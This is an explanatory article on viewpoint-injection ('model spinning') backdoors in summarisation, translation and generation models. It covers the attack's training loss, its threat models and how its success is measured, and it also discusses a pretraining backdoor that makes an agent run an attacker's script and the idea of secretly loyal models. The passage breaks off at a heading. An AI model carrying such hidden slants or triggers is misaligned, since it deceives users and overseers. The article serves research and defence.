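# Measuring backdoors that slant the output of text generation, summarisation and translation models

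## What a viewpoint-injection attack is

A viewpoint-injection attack tampers with a language model's training to make it slant its output whenever the input mentions a chosen name or topic, and work normally otherwise. For example, a compromised news summariser would write flattering summaries of articles that mention a certain company and ordinary summaries of the rest. The attacker does not have to alter the articles, because all the tampering happens before the model goes into use.

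Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), two security researchers at Cornell Tech, introduced the attack in July 2021 in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*. They called it "model spinning", from the public-relations sense of "spin", and tested it only on news summarisation, with positive sentiment as the only slant. In December 2021, *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) extended the attack to free text generation and translation, and to other slants such as insults. The longer paper was published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2022). A spun model (they write "spinned") is one trained to apply the slant, and a clean model is the same model trained without the attack.

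### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in its output, BART, the summarisation model in these experiments, computes a probability for each of the 50,265 tokens in its vocabulary. A search procedure then uses these probabilities to choose the text, so a modest shift in them can replace one acceptable sentence with another.

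A sequence-to-sequence model turns an input sequence of tokens, x = (x₁, …, xₖ), into an output sequence, y = (y₁, …, yₙ), which may have a different length. Summarisation and translation models work this way.

Developers usually train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or to fill in masked tokens, from a very large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular job from a smaller set of paired inputs and outputs. XSum, the main summarisation dataset in the 2021 work, pairs BBC articles with short summaries and has about 204,000 training examples. Pretraining takes a lot of computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite batches of up to 8,000 examples and around 500,000 iterations. Most people therefore download a model that somebody else has pretrained and often fine-tuned as well.

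### Conventional backdoors and spin

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a name or some other feature. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify inputs containing the trigger. It identifies BadNets (2017) as the first such attack. BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the resulting classifier gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch.

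Attacks on text followed the same pattern. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) made a sentiment classifier frequently label negative film reviews as positive if they mentioned "James Bond", and made a translation model render the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) planted a backdoor during pretraining that makes the model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger string, while its text stays coherent without the string. In all these cases, the output on a triggered input is wrong, and anyone who compares it with the input can see that.

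A spun model's output still fits its input. One of the test articles in the December paper reports that a lion has escaped from South Africa's Karoo National Park. The clean model's summary states neutrally that a three-year-old lion has escaped, though it puts the park in the wrong part of the country. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then inserted a trigger word ("Bolshevik" by default) into the article and gave it to models spun in different directions. The model with positive spin described "a badass lion". The model with negative spin wrote that the lion escaped "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion". The article does mention the mauling, but it happened at another park, near Johannesburg, and the summary creates its negative slant by placing it next to the escape.

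"Fitting the input" is a loose standard, however. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require a spun output to be plausible given the topic and context, but say it need not be true or even grammatical. For example, in the July paper, the spun summariser was given an article about the tyre maker Michelin without the trigger, and produced a summary saying the company had agreed to buy a Scottish business for an undisclosed sum. With the trigger inserted, the same model's summary described a completed purchase for £1.5bn, aimed at raising annual sales by 20%. At most one of these summaries can be faithful to the article.

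Both 2021 papers describe spinning as the first backdoor attack to exploit the fact that one input can have several acceptable outputs. That claim needs some qualification, because a year earlier Wallace and colleagues had already used an ordinary product name to trigger a slant in open-ended text. They poisoned a dialogue model so that the phrase "Apple iPhone" led it to make negative remarks. They sampled 100 continuations, judged the sentiment by hand, and compared the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one. With 150 poison examples that never mentioned the phrase, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative. The 2021 papers added the requirement that the slanted output also be a competent summary of the input article.

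### Why the job must allow more than one good answer

Let G(x) be the set of outputs that would count as good for an input x. The attacker needs a text in G(x) that also has the slant. A news article has many good summaries, some warmer than others, so the attack only has to move the model towards the warm ones.

Now suppose that G(x) has a single member. If that one right answer already has the slant, the attack changes nothing. If it doesn't, the attack can succeed only by producing an error, which makes it a conventional backdoor again. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give classification and part-of-speech tagging as examples of tasks that rule out spin for this reason. In classification one label is correct, and in part-of-speech tagging each word must receive its proper grammatical label.

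A model's freedom to choose its output varies with the task and the input. Wallace and colleagues found translation much harder to poison than their other tasks, and suggested that this is because the relation between a sentence and its translation is close to one-to-one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say spinning fails on some articles mainly because some news is so bleak that no coherent summary of it could be positive, and because the effect depends on where in the text the trigger falls.

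### The meta-task

The job the model is supposed to do, such as summarising, is its main task. The attacker's extra requirement on the output is the meta-task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define it formally as a predicate, a function that answers yes or no:

m : Y → {0, 1}

Here m(y) = 1 if the output y meets the attacker's requirement, and m(y) = 0 if it does not. Suppose the attacker wants favourable coverage of a town's mayor. Two summaries of the same report could both be fair but score differently. "The mayor opened the new bridge to cheering crowds" scores 1, while "The mayor opened the new bridge two years late" scores 0.

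A conventional backdoor also fits this definition, with a trivial m that checks whether the output is the wrong label the attacker wanted. Spin has no such fixed target because each article needs a different slanted summary, so another model has to check the outputs. For sentiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a separate classifier, and the meta-task accuracy is the share of outputs that it assigns to the attacker's chosen label. Any mistakes the classifier makes affect this figure.

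The predicate also takes only the output as its argument, so a summariser that responded to every article about the mayor with "What a wonderful day!" would pass every time. Something similar happened in the December experiments when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov switched off two corrective parts of the training, one of which rewards good summaries of triggered articles. Meta-task accuracy on triggered articles rose to between 99.5% and 100%, but ROUGE-1, a score of word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from about 40 to below 2. High meta-task accuracy is therefore evidence of spin only if the model also scores reasonably well on the main task.

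Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) later widened the definition in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They divide attacks into those with "concrete tasks", such as forcing a given label or inserting a given word, and those with meta-tasks, which they define as functions that the output must satisfy. They divide inputs in the same way. An attacker can select texts by matching a string, such as a name, or by using a function that recognises a subject, such as politics.

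### Who attacks whom

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe two settings. In one, the platform attack, the attacker runs the spun model and publishes its output, such as slanted summaries or translations of news articles, on social media. The targets are the readers. Platforms try to detect bots, but they don't always prohibit automated text, which is commonly used for legitimate purposes such as news and sports summaries.

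In a supply-chain attack, the attacker inserts the slant into a model that somebody else is building. The attacker can add slanted examples to a dataset on which others will train, or publish a spun model for others to download, either as a general pretrained model or as one already fine-tuned for a task. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, and the difference affects what researchers can claim from an experiment. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies only data, and the victim trains on it using their own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker is in a much stronger position because they control the training and hand over the finished model.

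In either setting, the attacker cannot control what people later feed into the model, so the triggers are ordinary names. For example, a summariser spun in favour of a politician has to respond to articles by journalists who know nothing of the attack. An attacker who could edit those articles or their summaries would have little reason to spin the model.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, study a third setting, in which the model's builder attacks its users. The builder fine-tunes a pretrained model to plant a bias on some topic for ideological reasons, then releases the result on a model-sharing site. A suspicious user can test the model's general ability and try standard methods for removing backdoors, but knows nothing about the trigger. Das and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which an outsider gets poisoned data into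 the builder's training set and must keep the poisoning rate (the attacker's share of the training examples) low enough to escape notice. Most studies stay at 5% or less, but a malicious builder can poison as much of the data as it likes. The contrast is less sharp for spinning than for backdoors in general, since the July 2021 paper already assumed an attacker in control of training. The 2026 study is new in treating the model's users as the victims and in deliberately testing high poisoning rates.

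The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats the malicious builder as part of a broader concern about secretly loyal models. It defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Its examples of such an actor include an executive at an AI company.

### The three-run comparison

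Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a method they call differential testing to find out whether a model applies spin. They run the spun model on each test input with and without the trigger inserted, and the clean model on the input with the trigger. They then score all three outputs on both the main task and the meta-task.

| Runs compared | What differs | What the gap isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Spun model without the trigger; spun model with it | The trigger | How far the trigger moves the spun model |
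| Spun model with the trigger; clean model with it | The training | What the attack adds on triggered inputs |
| Spun model without the trigger; clean model with it | Both | Nothing by itself; similar scores suggest that the slant stays off until the trigger appears |

An effect comes from the attack and depends on the trigger if it appears in two comparisons. The first compares the spun model's outputs with and without the trigger. This is not enough alone, because a name can carry good or bad associations in any model, and a word inserted where it does not belong may spoil a summary even if nobody has attacked the model. The second compares the spun and clean models on triggered inputs. This rules out those explanations, but a spun model whose output had become more positive on every topic would show the same gap.

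The July paper includes a fourth run, the clean model on the plain input, which shows the effect of the trigger by itself. Replacing one word of each article with a trigger lowered the clean model's ROUGE-1 from 41.63 to 41.01 and left its sentiment score at 0.41. In the model spun on the word "Twitter", the trigger lowered ROUGE-1 from 41.71 to 39.29 and raised sentiment from 0.40 to 0.69. So the word replacement alone probably caused about 0.6 of the 2.4-point drop in ROUGE-1, while the spin caused the whole rise in sentiment.

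The December paper is less clear on this point. It reports the same ROUGE-1 score for the clean model, 41.7, for triggers as different as "Twitter" and the made-up name "Sal Manilla", which suggests that it used a single baseline figure for many triggers. If that figure comes from articles without the trigger, the reported losses in quality include some damage that inserting the trigger would do to any model's output.

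An outsider examining a released model seldom has a clean copy of it. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, define slant within a single model as a difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(output takes the stance | concept present) − P(output takes the stance | concept absent)

This extends the comparison of the spun model with itself from a trigger word to a concept, such as a public figure or an ideology. It cannot distinguish an attack from a bias the model learned from ordinary training data. Min and colleagues use other companies' models as a partial substitute for the clean copy. Their audit flags a model that gives nearly the same answer every time when most of the other models answer differently. They treat a flag as a reason to look more closely and draw no conclusion about intent.

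Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, applied a comparison of this kind to models already in public use. In a pre-registered experiment, they asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. Their statistical model subtracts each AI model's general leniency and each story's general severity, leaving the extra favour a company's models show towards that company. On this scale, 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the company and entirely unfavourable ones about its rivals. The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, with no evidence of an effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The experiment does not distinguish between the three causes Finke and Casper consider: deliberate design, a side effect of other training choices,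 and a tendency that arose in the models without either.

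## How a model is trained to slant its output

Training a language model means adjusting its weights many thousands of times to lower a number called the loss. In summarisation, the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the words of the human-written summary. At each step, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker who wants slanted summaries therefore needs a loss that falls as the slant grows.

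### Why ordinary training was not enough

The obvious method is to train the model on articles that mention the chosen name, paired with flattering summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that for most names no such pairs exist, and a new politician may not even have the articles. Somebody would have to write the summaries by hand. In 2021 the attacker could not generate them automatically, because that required a model that writes slanted summaries on demand, which the attacker was still trying to build.

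That obstacle has largely gone. Das and colleagues used slanted answers written by GPT-4 for one of their attacks, and they suggest that attack outperformed their others because of the quality of those answers. The 2021 method is still useful for understanding the measurements, because its loss has a separate term for each property that a test of a spun model has to check.

Instead of using slanted examples, an attacker can use a sentiment classifier to score the model's output during training. But the classifier takes words as input, and a summariser in training produces only a list of probabilities for each position. Turning these into words means choosing one token per position, for instance the most probable. A small change in the probabilities usually does not change the choice, but occasionally it switches it to another word. The gradient cannot pass through this step, so the training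 software cannot work out which weights to change to get the desired score.

### Task stacking and pseudo-words

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's solution, "adversarial task stacking", connects the classifier directly to the summariser and skips the choice of words. A classifier normally begins by looking up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In the stacked arrangement, it receives a weighted average of all the embeddings in its vocabulary:

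pseudo-word = p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + p_V E_V

Here pⱼ is the probability that the summariser gives to token j at that position, Eⱼ is the classifier's embedding of token j, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the summariser is about to describe a lion and gives "young" a probability of 0.7, "magnificent" 0.2 and "dangerous" 0.1. The pseudo-word is 70% "young", 20% "magnificent" and 10% "dangerous". If a little more "magnificent" would make the classifier's output more positive, the next gradient update raises the probability of that word.

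Training changes only the summariser's weights and leaves the classifier frozen. Otherwise the loss could fall because the classifier had learned to label everything positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also had to exclude padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length. The summarisation loss ignores padding, so a model could score well with the classifier by filling that space with positive words, without changing the summary.

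The weighted average makes sense only if token j is the same token in both models. BART and the classifiers share a vocabulary, but the German–English translation model shares only 23,283 of its 58,101 tokens with them, and the Russian–English model only 20,410 of its 62,518. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the content lost in this mismatch harms both the translation and the slant. Weak translation results may therefore be partly due to the mismatched vocabularies.

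The classifier was trained on real text, so it may score a pseudo-word that blends three adjectives differently from the adjective the summariser finally prints. Meta-task accuracy therefore has to be measured on finished text. Later work on reasoning models suggests that this gap need not be serious. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* calls the same weighted sum "soft tokens", and *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) found that training on such mixtures and then running the model on ordinary tokens worked best.

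### The four-part loss

For each training article x with its human-written summary y, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make a copy x* that contains the trigger, with a matching summary ỹ. The summary ỹ is not slanted. Let z be the label that the attacker wants from the classifier, such as "positive", and z̄ the opposite label. L_main measures how far the model is from the reference summary, and L_meta is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the stated label. If the classifier is 90% sure that a summary is positive, L_meta for "positive" is about 0.1; if it is only 10% sure, L_meta is about 2.3. The full loss is:

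ℓ = α L_main(x, y) + (1 − α) L_meta(x*, z) + (1/c) [α L_main(x*, ỹ) + (1 − α) L_meta(x, z̄)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the main task and the meta-task. The constant c scales down the two terms in square brackets, called compensatory losses. The last column below shows the weights for α = 0.9 and c = 4, the values that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used for text generation.

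| Term | Article | What lowers the term | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_main(x, y) | Without trigger | An ordinary, accurate summary | α | 0.9 |
| L_meta(x*, z) | With trigger | The attacker's slant | 1 − α | 0.1 |
| L_main(x*, ỹ) | With trigger | An ordinary, accurate summary | α/c | 0.225 |
| L_meta(x, z̄) | Without trigger | The opposite slant | (1 − α)/c | 0.025 |

When an article contains the trigger, one term rewards slant while another rewards closeness to an unslanted summary, so some loss of ROUGE is expected. The last term is meant to keep the slant out of summaries of ordinary articles. If the attacker's label is "positive", this term rewards negative summaries of those articles, rather than neutral ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left this term out for toxicity because the toxicity classifier had no "non-toxic" label. For entailment, they used "neutral" as the opposite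 label.

### Setting α automatically

An attacker can try many values of α and keep the best. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) studied an attacker who couldn't do this, because they could change the code that computes the loss but never saw the data or the finished model. They treated the backdoor as a second task competing with the main task in the same model, and balanced the two with the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which calculates the weight on each task's loss during training.

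Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, had adapted this algorithm to large neural networks. Let g₁ be the gradient of the main-task loss and g₂ the gradient of the meta-task loss. MGDA picks the α that makes the combined gradient αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ as short as possible. For two tasks there is an exact answer:

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², limited to the range 0 to 1

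If the gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 3, then α = 9/10. The task with the smaller gradient gets the larger weight, and a small step along the combined gradient lowers both losses by the same amount. If the shortest combination has length zero, the algorithm has found no direction that improves both tasks.

Many compromises can meet that condition. As Sener and Koltun note, if one model is better at the first task and another at the second, nobody can rank them without deciding how much each task matters. Nothing in MGDA specifies how much slant the attacker wants, so the workable balance it finds may not be the one the attacker would choose. The constant c is still set by hand.

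### How the weights change the scores

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report results for the summariser with positive spin in 42 settings, which combine seven choices for α (six fixed values and MGDA) with six values of c. The results with MGDA are below. For comparison, the clean model scores 41.7 on ROUGE-1, and the classifier labels 41.2% of its summaries positive.

| c | Positive, trigger | Positive, no trigger | ROUGE-1, trigger | ROUGE-1, no trigger |
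|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.1% | 21.7% | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| 2 | 55.5% | 32.8% | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 65.3% | 40.3% | 40.2 | 41.9 |
| 8 | 55.8% | 41.0% | 40.5 | 41.9 |
| 16 | 58.6% | 40.9% | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| ∞ | 99.5% | 40.8% | 1.8 | 41.5 |

When c is infinite, the compensatory terms vanish, so training no longer rewards a proper summary of an article that contains the trigger, and summaries of such articles collapse at every value of α. On articles without the trigger, these models score almost the same as the clean model.

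The opposite failure occurs at α = 0.99 and c = 1. ROUGE-1 on triggered articles is 41.9, slightly above the clean model, but only 40.8% of the summaries are positive, so the model has no slant. Neither measure is enough alone to judge an attack, because the collapsed models have the highest meta-task accuracy of the 42 settings and this failed attack ties for the highest triggered ROUGE-1. MGDA with c = 4 gives 65.3% positive summaries and a triggered ROUGE-1 of 40.2, and every setting with a higher share of positive summaries has a lower triggered ROUGE-1.

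Much of the pattern follows from the balance between two competing terms on triggered articles, accuracy with weight α/c and slant with weight 1 − α. The ratio of these weights is α/(c(1 − α)). At most 45.4% of triggered summaries are positive in the five fixed settings where this ratio is above 12, compared with at least 50.5% in all the others, where it is 9.5 or less. When the ratio is very small, summary quality falls. At α = 0.3 and c = 16, where the ratio is below 0.03, ROUGE-1 drops to 33.7 and 74.5% of triggered summaries are positive.

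The row for c = 1 shows another reason to compare with the clean model. The trigger roughly doubles the spun model's share of positive summaries, but the clean model's share is 41.2%, barely below the 43.1% that the spun model reaches with the trigger. Nearly all of the difference between 21.7% without the trigger and 43.1% with it exists because the opposite-label term has made the ordinary summaries more negative. A tester who had only the spun model would find that the trigger changes its output, but could not tell that the unusual summaries were the ones without the trigger.

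The smaller differences in the grid are less reliable. Slant with MGDA rises to 65.3% at c = 4, falls to 55.8% at c = 8 and rises again to 58.6% at c = 16, although weaker compensation ought to allow more slant. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so some of this variation may be chance. They also scale both compensatory terms by the same c, so the grid cannot show exactly how much each contributes.

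Researchers now use the term "reward over-optimisation" for the kind of collapse seen at infinite c. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model trained too hard against an imperfect score keeps raising its score while its real quality stalls and then falls. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) observed this in an image generator in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*. Fine-tuning it directly towards a target score raised that score, but the images matched their prompts less well and became less varied.

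A standard safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Shin and colleagues give the ideal result of such training, which in the notation of spinning would be:

p*(y) ∝ p_clean(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here p_clean(y) is the probability that the clean model writes y, r(y) is the score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model mostly writes texts that the clean model might have written, favouring those with high scores, which fairly describes successful spin. As β approaches zero, the score almost entirely determines what the model writes. In the 2021 loss, the accuracy term for triggered articles restrains the model in a similar way, but pulls it towards a human-written summary rather than the clean model.

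Even with that term, the classifier's biases can show in the text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that pseudo-words shift the whole distribution of words rather than forcing particular ones into the output. But in one sample from their text generator, which continues the escaped-lion story, "fantastic" appears three times in four sentences.

### Longer training

The amount of slant also depends on when training stops. In the July 2021 experiments, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov normally trained for 200,000 steps, after which the model spun on "Twitter" had a ROUGE-1 of 39.3 and a sentiment score of 0.69 on triggered articles. After 300,000 steps, summary quality, measured by ROUGE-1, had recovered to 41.8, but sentiment had fallen to 0.49, against 0.40 without the trigger. The extra training reduced the sentiment gap due to the trigger from 0.29 to 0.09, or by about two-thirds.

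Both 2021 papers call these steps "epochs", which normally means complete passes through the training data. At four articles per step, 300,000 steps come to about six passes. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found the reverse over a similar span. Its attack, which used only poisoned data and aimed to cause misclassification, changed most after three to six epochs. The paper suggests stopping training early as a possible defence. A plausible reason for the difference is that the spinning loss also keeps training the model towards ordinary summaries of triggered articles, while a poisoned example trains it only towards the attacker's answer.

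### Larger models

Most of the summarisation experiments used BART-base, which has 140 million parameters (adjustable weights). Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also spun BART-large, which has 406 million. BART-large's summaries of triggered articles scored higher on ROUGE-1 (42.9 against 40.2), and they conjecture that newer and bigger models would give even better results. But compared with their clean versions, BART-large lost more ROUGE-1 than BART-base (2.2 points against 1.5), and its share of positive summaries on triggered articles rose less (19.8 points against 24.6).

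That is weak evidence that size protects a model. BART-large had been fine-tuned on XSum before the attack, so the two models differed in more than size. The estimate for the larger model is also unstable. In July, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had measured a sentiment of 0.51 with the trigger "Twitter" and 0.41 without it, a gap of only 10 points.

Studies of poisoned training data have mostly found that larger models are more susceptible. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) found that poisoning produced a stronger negative slant in larger models. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, a model with 3 billion parameters had more than twice the misclassification rate of one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that susceptibility grew with size in most of the model families it tested,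 though in Google's Gemma-2 it probably fell.

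## Scoring success: sentiment, toxicity and entailment

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's aim counts as met. Let f be the attacked model, let x*₁ … x*_N be test inputs that contain the trigger, and let s be a test that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then:

attack success rate = (1/N) Σ s(f(x*ᵢ))

If the attacker wants one fixed output, s can be a simple comparison. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels a text containing the string "tq" as negative. The test only has to check the label, and several of the attacks in Lyu's dissertation reach success rates of almost 100%.

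Exact matching fails for spin because spin has no fixed target output. The positive summary of the escaped-lion article called the animal "badass". The article also reports that officials were confident of recapturing it, so "Rangers are confident of finding the missing lion" would be a positive summary too. A search for "badass" would miss that summary, and a search for a longer list of cheerful words would wrongly count "the rescue was not a success" as positive.

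Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore use a classifier φ as the test. If z is the label the attacker wants, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

meta-task accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[φ(f(x*ᵢ)) = z]

### One success in 32 attempts

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each input. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of several models' pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer's command line. In their most effective attack, the trigger is a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the backdoored model responds with a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

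This payload is fixed, so string matching can detect it. Hu and colleagues also used a language model to check up to 200 matching outputs per setting. It classified 98.5% of the commands triggered by file paths as ones that would run the script if pasted into a terminal.

Their abstract gives a success rate of roughly 92% for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The exact figure is 92.7%. This count is generous because they drew 32 outputs for each of 995 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one output contained the command.

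Suppose that every prompt has the same chance p of success on each draw, and that the draws are independent. All 32 draws fail with probability (1 − p)³², so:

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

(1 − p)³² = 0.073

p = 1 − 0.073^(1/32) ≈ 0.079

An average success rate of about 7.9% per output is therefore enough to produce the 92.7%. No lower average could produce it, because repeated draws help the attacker most when every prompt has the same chance of success. If the model instead always succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and never on the rest, its average rate per output would also be 92.7%.

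Hu and colleagues give the measured rate per output in an appendix, and it lies between these extremes. The table shows averages over three training runs for the file-path trigger.

| Model size (parameters) | At least one success in 32 | Lowest rate per output compatible with it | Measured rate per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
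| 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |

The backdoor failed on all 32 draws for 7.3% of prompts. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of success on each draw, this would happen to practically none of them, so some prompts must set off the backdoor far more readily than others.

The counting rule also changes the comparison between models. The largest model's success rate is less than twice the middle model's on the any-of-32 count, but nearly five times as high per output. The any-of-32 count also shrinks the differences between training runs. The largest model's three runs range from 87.9% to 96.7% on that count, and from 37.2% to 61.8% per output.

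Hu and colleagues defend the generous count by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument is fair when a single command can compromise a machine. But the 92.7% figure is easy to misread, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 warned readers in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) that it is not the probability of an attack in a single run.

The same rule would be almost useless for spin. The insult classifier in the 2021 experiments labels about 8% of the clean model's summaries as insults. If each of 32 draws independently had an 8% chance of that label, an unattacked model would score 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem because their clean models never produced the command. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count one summary per article, but they still need the clean model's score to interpret the result.

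### The three meta-tasks

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used unmodified classifiers from a public library. All are based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that developers often adapt to classify text.

| Meta-task | Classifier | Training data | Attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | RoBERTa model with 124.5 million parameters | Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative | "Positive" or "negative" |
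| Toxicity | RoBERTa model with 124.7 million parameters from Detoxify, an open-source project | Online comments rated for toxicity | General toxicity or "insult" |
| Entailment | MNLI model with 355.4 million parameters | Sentence pairs labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction | Entailment of the word "success" or "disaster" |

Entailment means that one text supports another. For example, "The mayor opened the new bridge two years late" entails "The bridge opened late". A classifier trained on MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs, takes a premise and a hypothesis as input. In the attack, the premise is the model's summary and the hypothesis is a single word.

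### Scores on XSum

The next table gives the summariser's results on XSum's 11,332 test articles. The gain is the spun model's score with the trigger minus the clean model's score. A high baseline leaves less room for a gain, so the last column divides the gain by the share of summaries that did not already have the target label.

| Target | Clean model | Spun, no trigger | Spun, trigger | Gain in points | Gain as share of room |
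|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 24.1 | 41% |
| Negative | 58.8% | 58.8% | 73.6% | 14.8 | 36% |
| General toxicity | 31.3% | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 | 26% |
| Insult | 8.0% | 9.3% | 21.4% | 13.4 | 15% |
| Entails "success" | 14.6% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 28.8 | 34% |
| Entails "disaster" | 9.3% | 8.0% | 47.6% | 38.3 | 42% |

The published table gives the clean model's insult score as 8.4%, but both differences printed beside it imply 8.0%. If 8.4% is right, the gain is 13.0 points.

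Negative spin has the highest score with the trigger, 73.6%, but the second-smallest gain, because most of the clean model's summaries already count as negative. Adjusting for how far each score could rise above its baseline (last column) changes the order again. Positive spin trails "disaster" by 14 points in raw gain but by only about one point after the adjustment. Insult has the smallest gain on both measures, even though its score rose to more than 2.5 times the baseline.

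Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the overall effect as an increase of 20–30%. Only the gains for "positive" and "success" fall in that range. Three of the others are smaller, and the gain for "disaster" is larger.

With more than 11,000 test articles, the standard error of each share is below half a point, so the choice of articles cannot explain gains of this size. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. In the pretraining study, which tested a different kind of attack, three runs of the middle-sized model with identical settings had per-output success rates ranging from 1.5% to 25.7%.

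Counting labels ignores how much the sentiment score changes. Suppose the classifier labels a summary positive when its score for "positive" passes 0.5. A summary that moves from 0.45 to 0.55 then counts as much as one that moves from 0.05 to 0.95, while a move from 0.05 to 0.45 isn't counted. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov partly make up for this by plotting the classifier's scores article by article. The plots show that positive spin shifts a large number of summaries, but many remain clearly negative.

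### The same classifier trains and grades

The same classifier supplies the gradient during training and measures the attack's success afterwards. A model trained this way may learn to produce text that this classifier scores as positive but a reader would not. The models whose summaries collapsed when training stopped rewarding accuracy are an extreme case.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a second sentiment classifier in one text-generation experiment. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a classifier on the same Yelp reviews, and then spun a generator against it. With the trigger, 97.1% of that generator's outputs counted as positive, compared with 94.4% for a generator spun against the RoBERTa classifier.

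This test checked whether the attack works when the generator and the classifier have different vocabularies, and it doesn't seem to score the output independently. The unattacked generator is the same in both cases, but it scores 48.3% in one and 39.6% in the other. The obvious explanation is that each classifier scored the generator trained against it. If so, two classifiers trained on the same reviews differ by almost nine points on text from the same unattacked model. That gap is more than half the gain for negative spin in summarisation.

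A better test would train the model against one classifier and grade it with another, preferably one trained on different data. The December paper reports neither such a test nor human ratings. Wallace and colleagues' check was stronger in this respect because they judged their poisoned model's output by hand. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could have asked people to label a few hundred summaries without telling them which model wrote each one.

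One piece of evidence in the paper does not rely on the meta-task classifiers. To detect spun models, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a general-purpose sentence-similarity model to compare outputs with and without the trigger, and the trigger causes an unusually large change. This confirms that the output changes, but not that it becomes more positive or more toxic.

### From Yelp reviews to news

The sentiment classifier was trained on people's opinions of businesses and has only two labels, so it had to label even a neutral report of a court date or a council vote positive or negative. It labelled 41.2% of the clean model's summaries positive and the other 58.8% negative. Some of the gain may come from neutral summaries whose scores shifted slightly across the boundary between the two labels.

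The labels can fit other kinds of text badly. On a collection of American patents, the classifier labels 83.6% of the clean model's summaries as positive. Patents describe inventions in technical language, so it is unlikely that this many summaries express a favourable opinion. The classifier probably associates descriptions of what a product does with good reviews.

Even if the classifier is right about tone, it scores the text as a whole, whereas an attacker who wants good publicity for a company cares about how the text treats that company. The summary "Victims of the bank's fraud celebrate a record payout" is cheerful but damaging to the bank. None of the sample summaries in the December paper mentions the trigger word, and their slant applies to whatever the article is about, such as the lion.

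Another test article describes a parliamentary election in Livingston, a Scottish town whose mines have closed. The negatively spun model wrote that local people were disappointed by a lack of progress in the country's mining sector. In the article, the Labour candidate complains about a lack of progress by the Scottish government. The summary therefore changes both who is complaining and what the complaint is about, but its sentiment label would be the same as that of a fair summary with a gloomy emphasis.

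### Why ordinary summaries count as toxic

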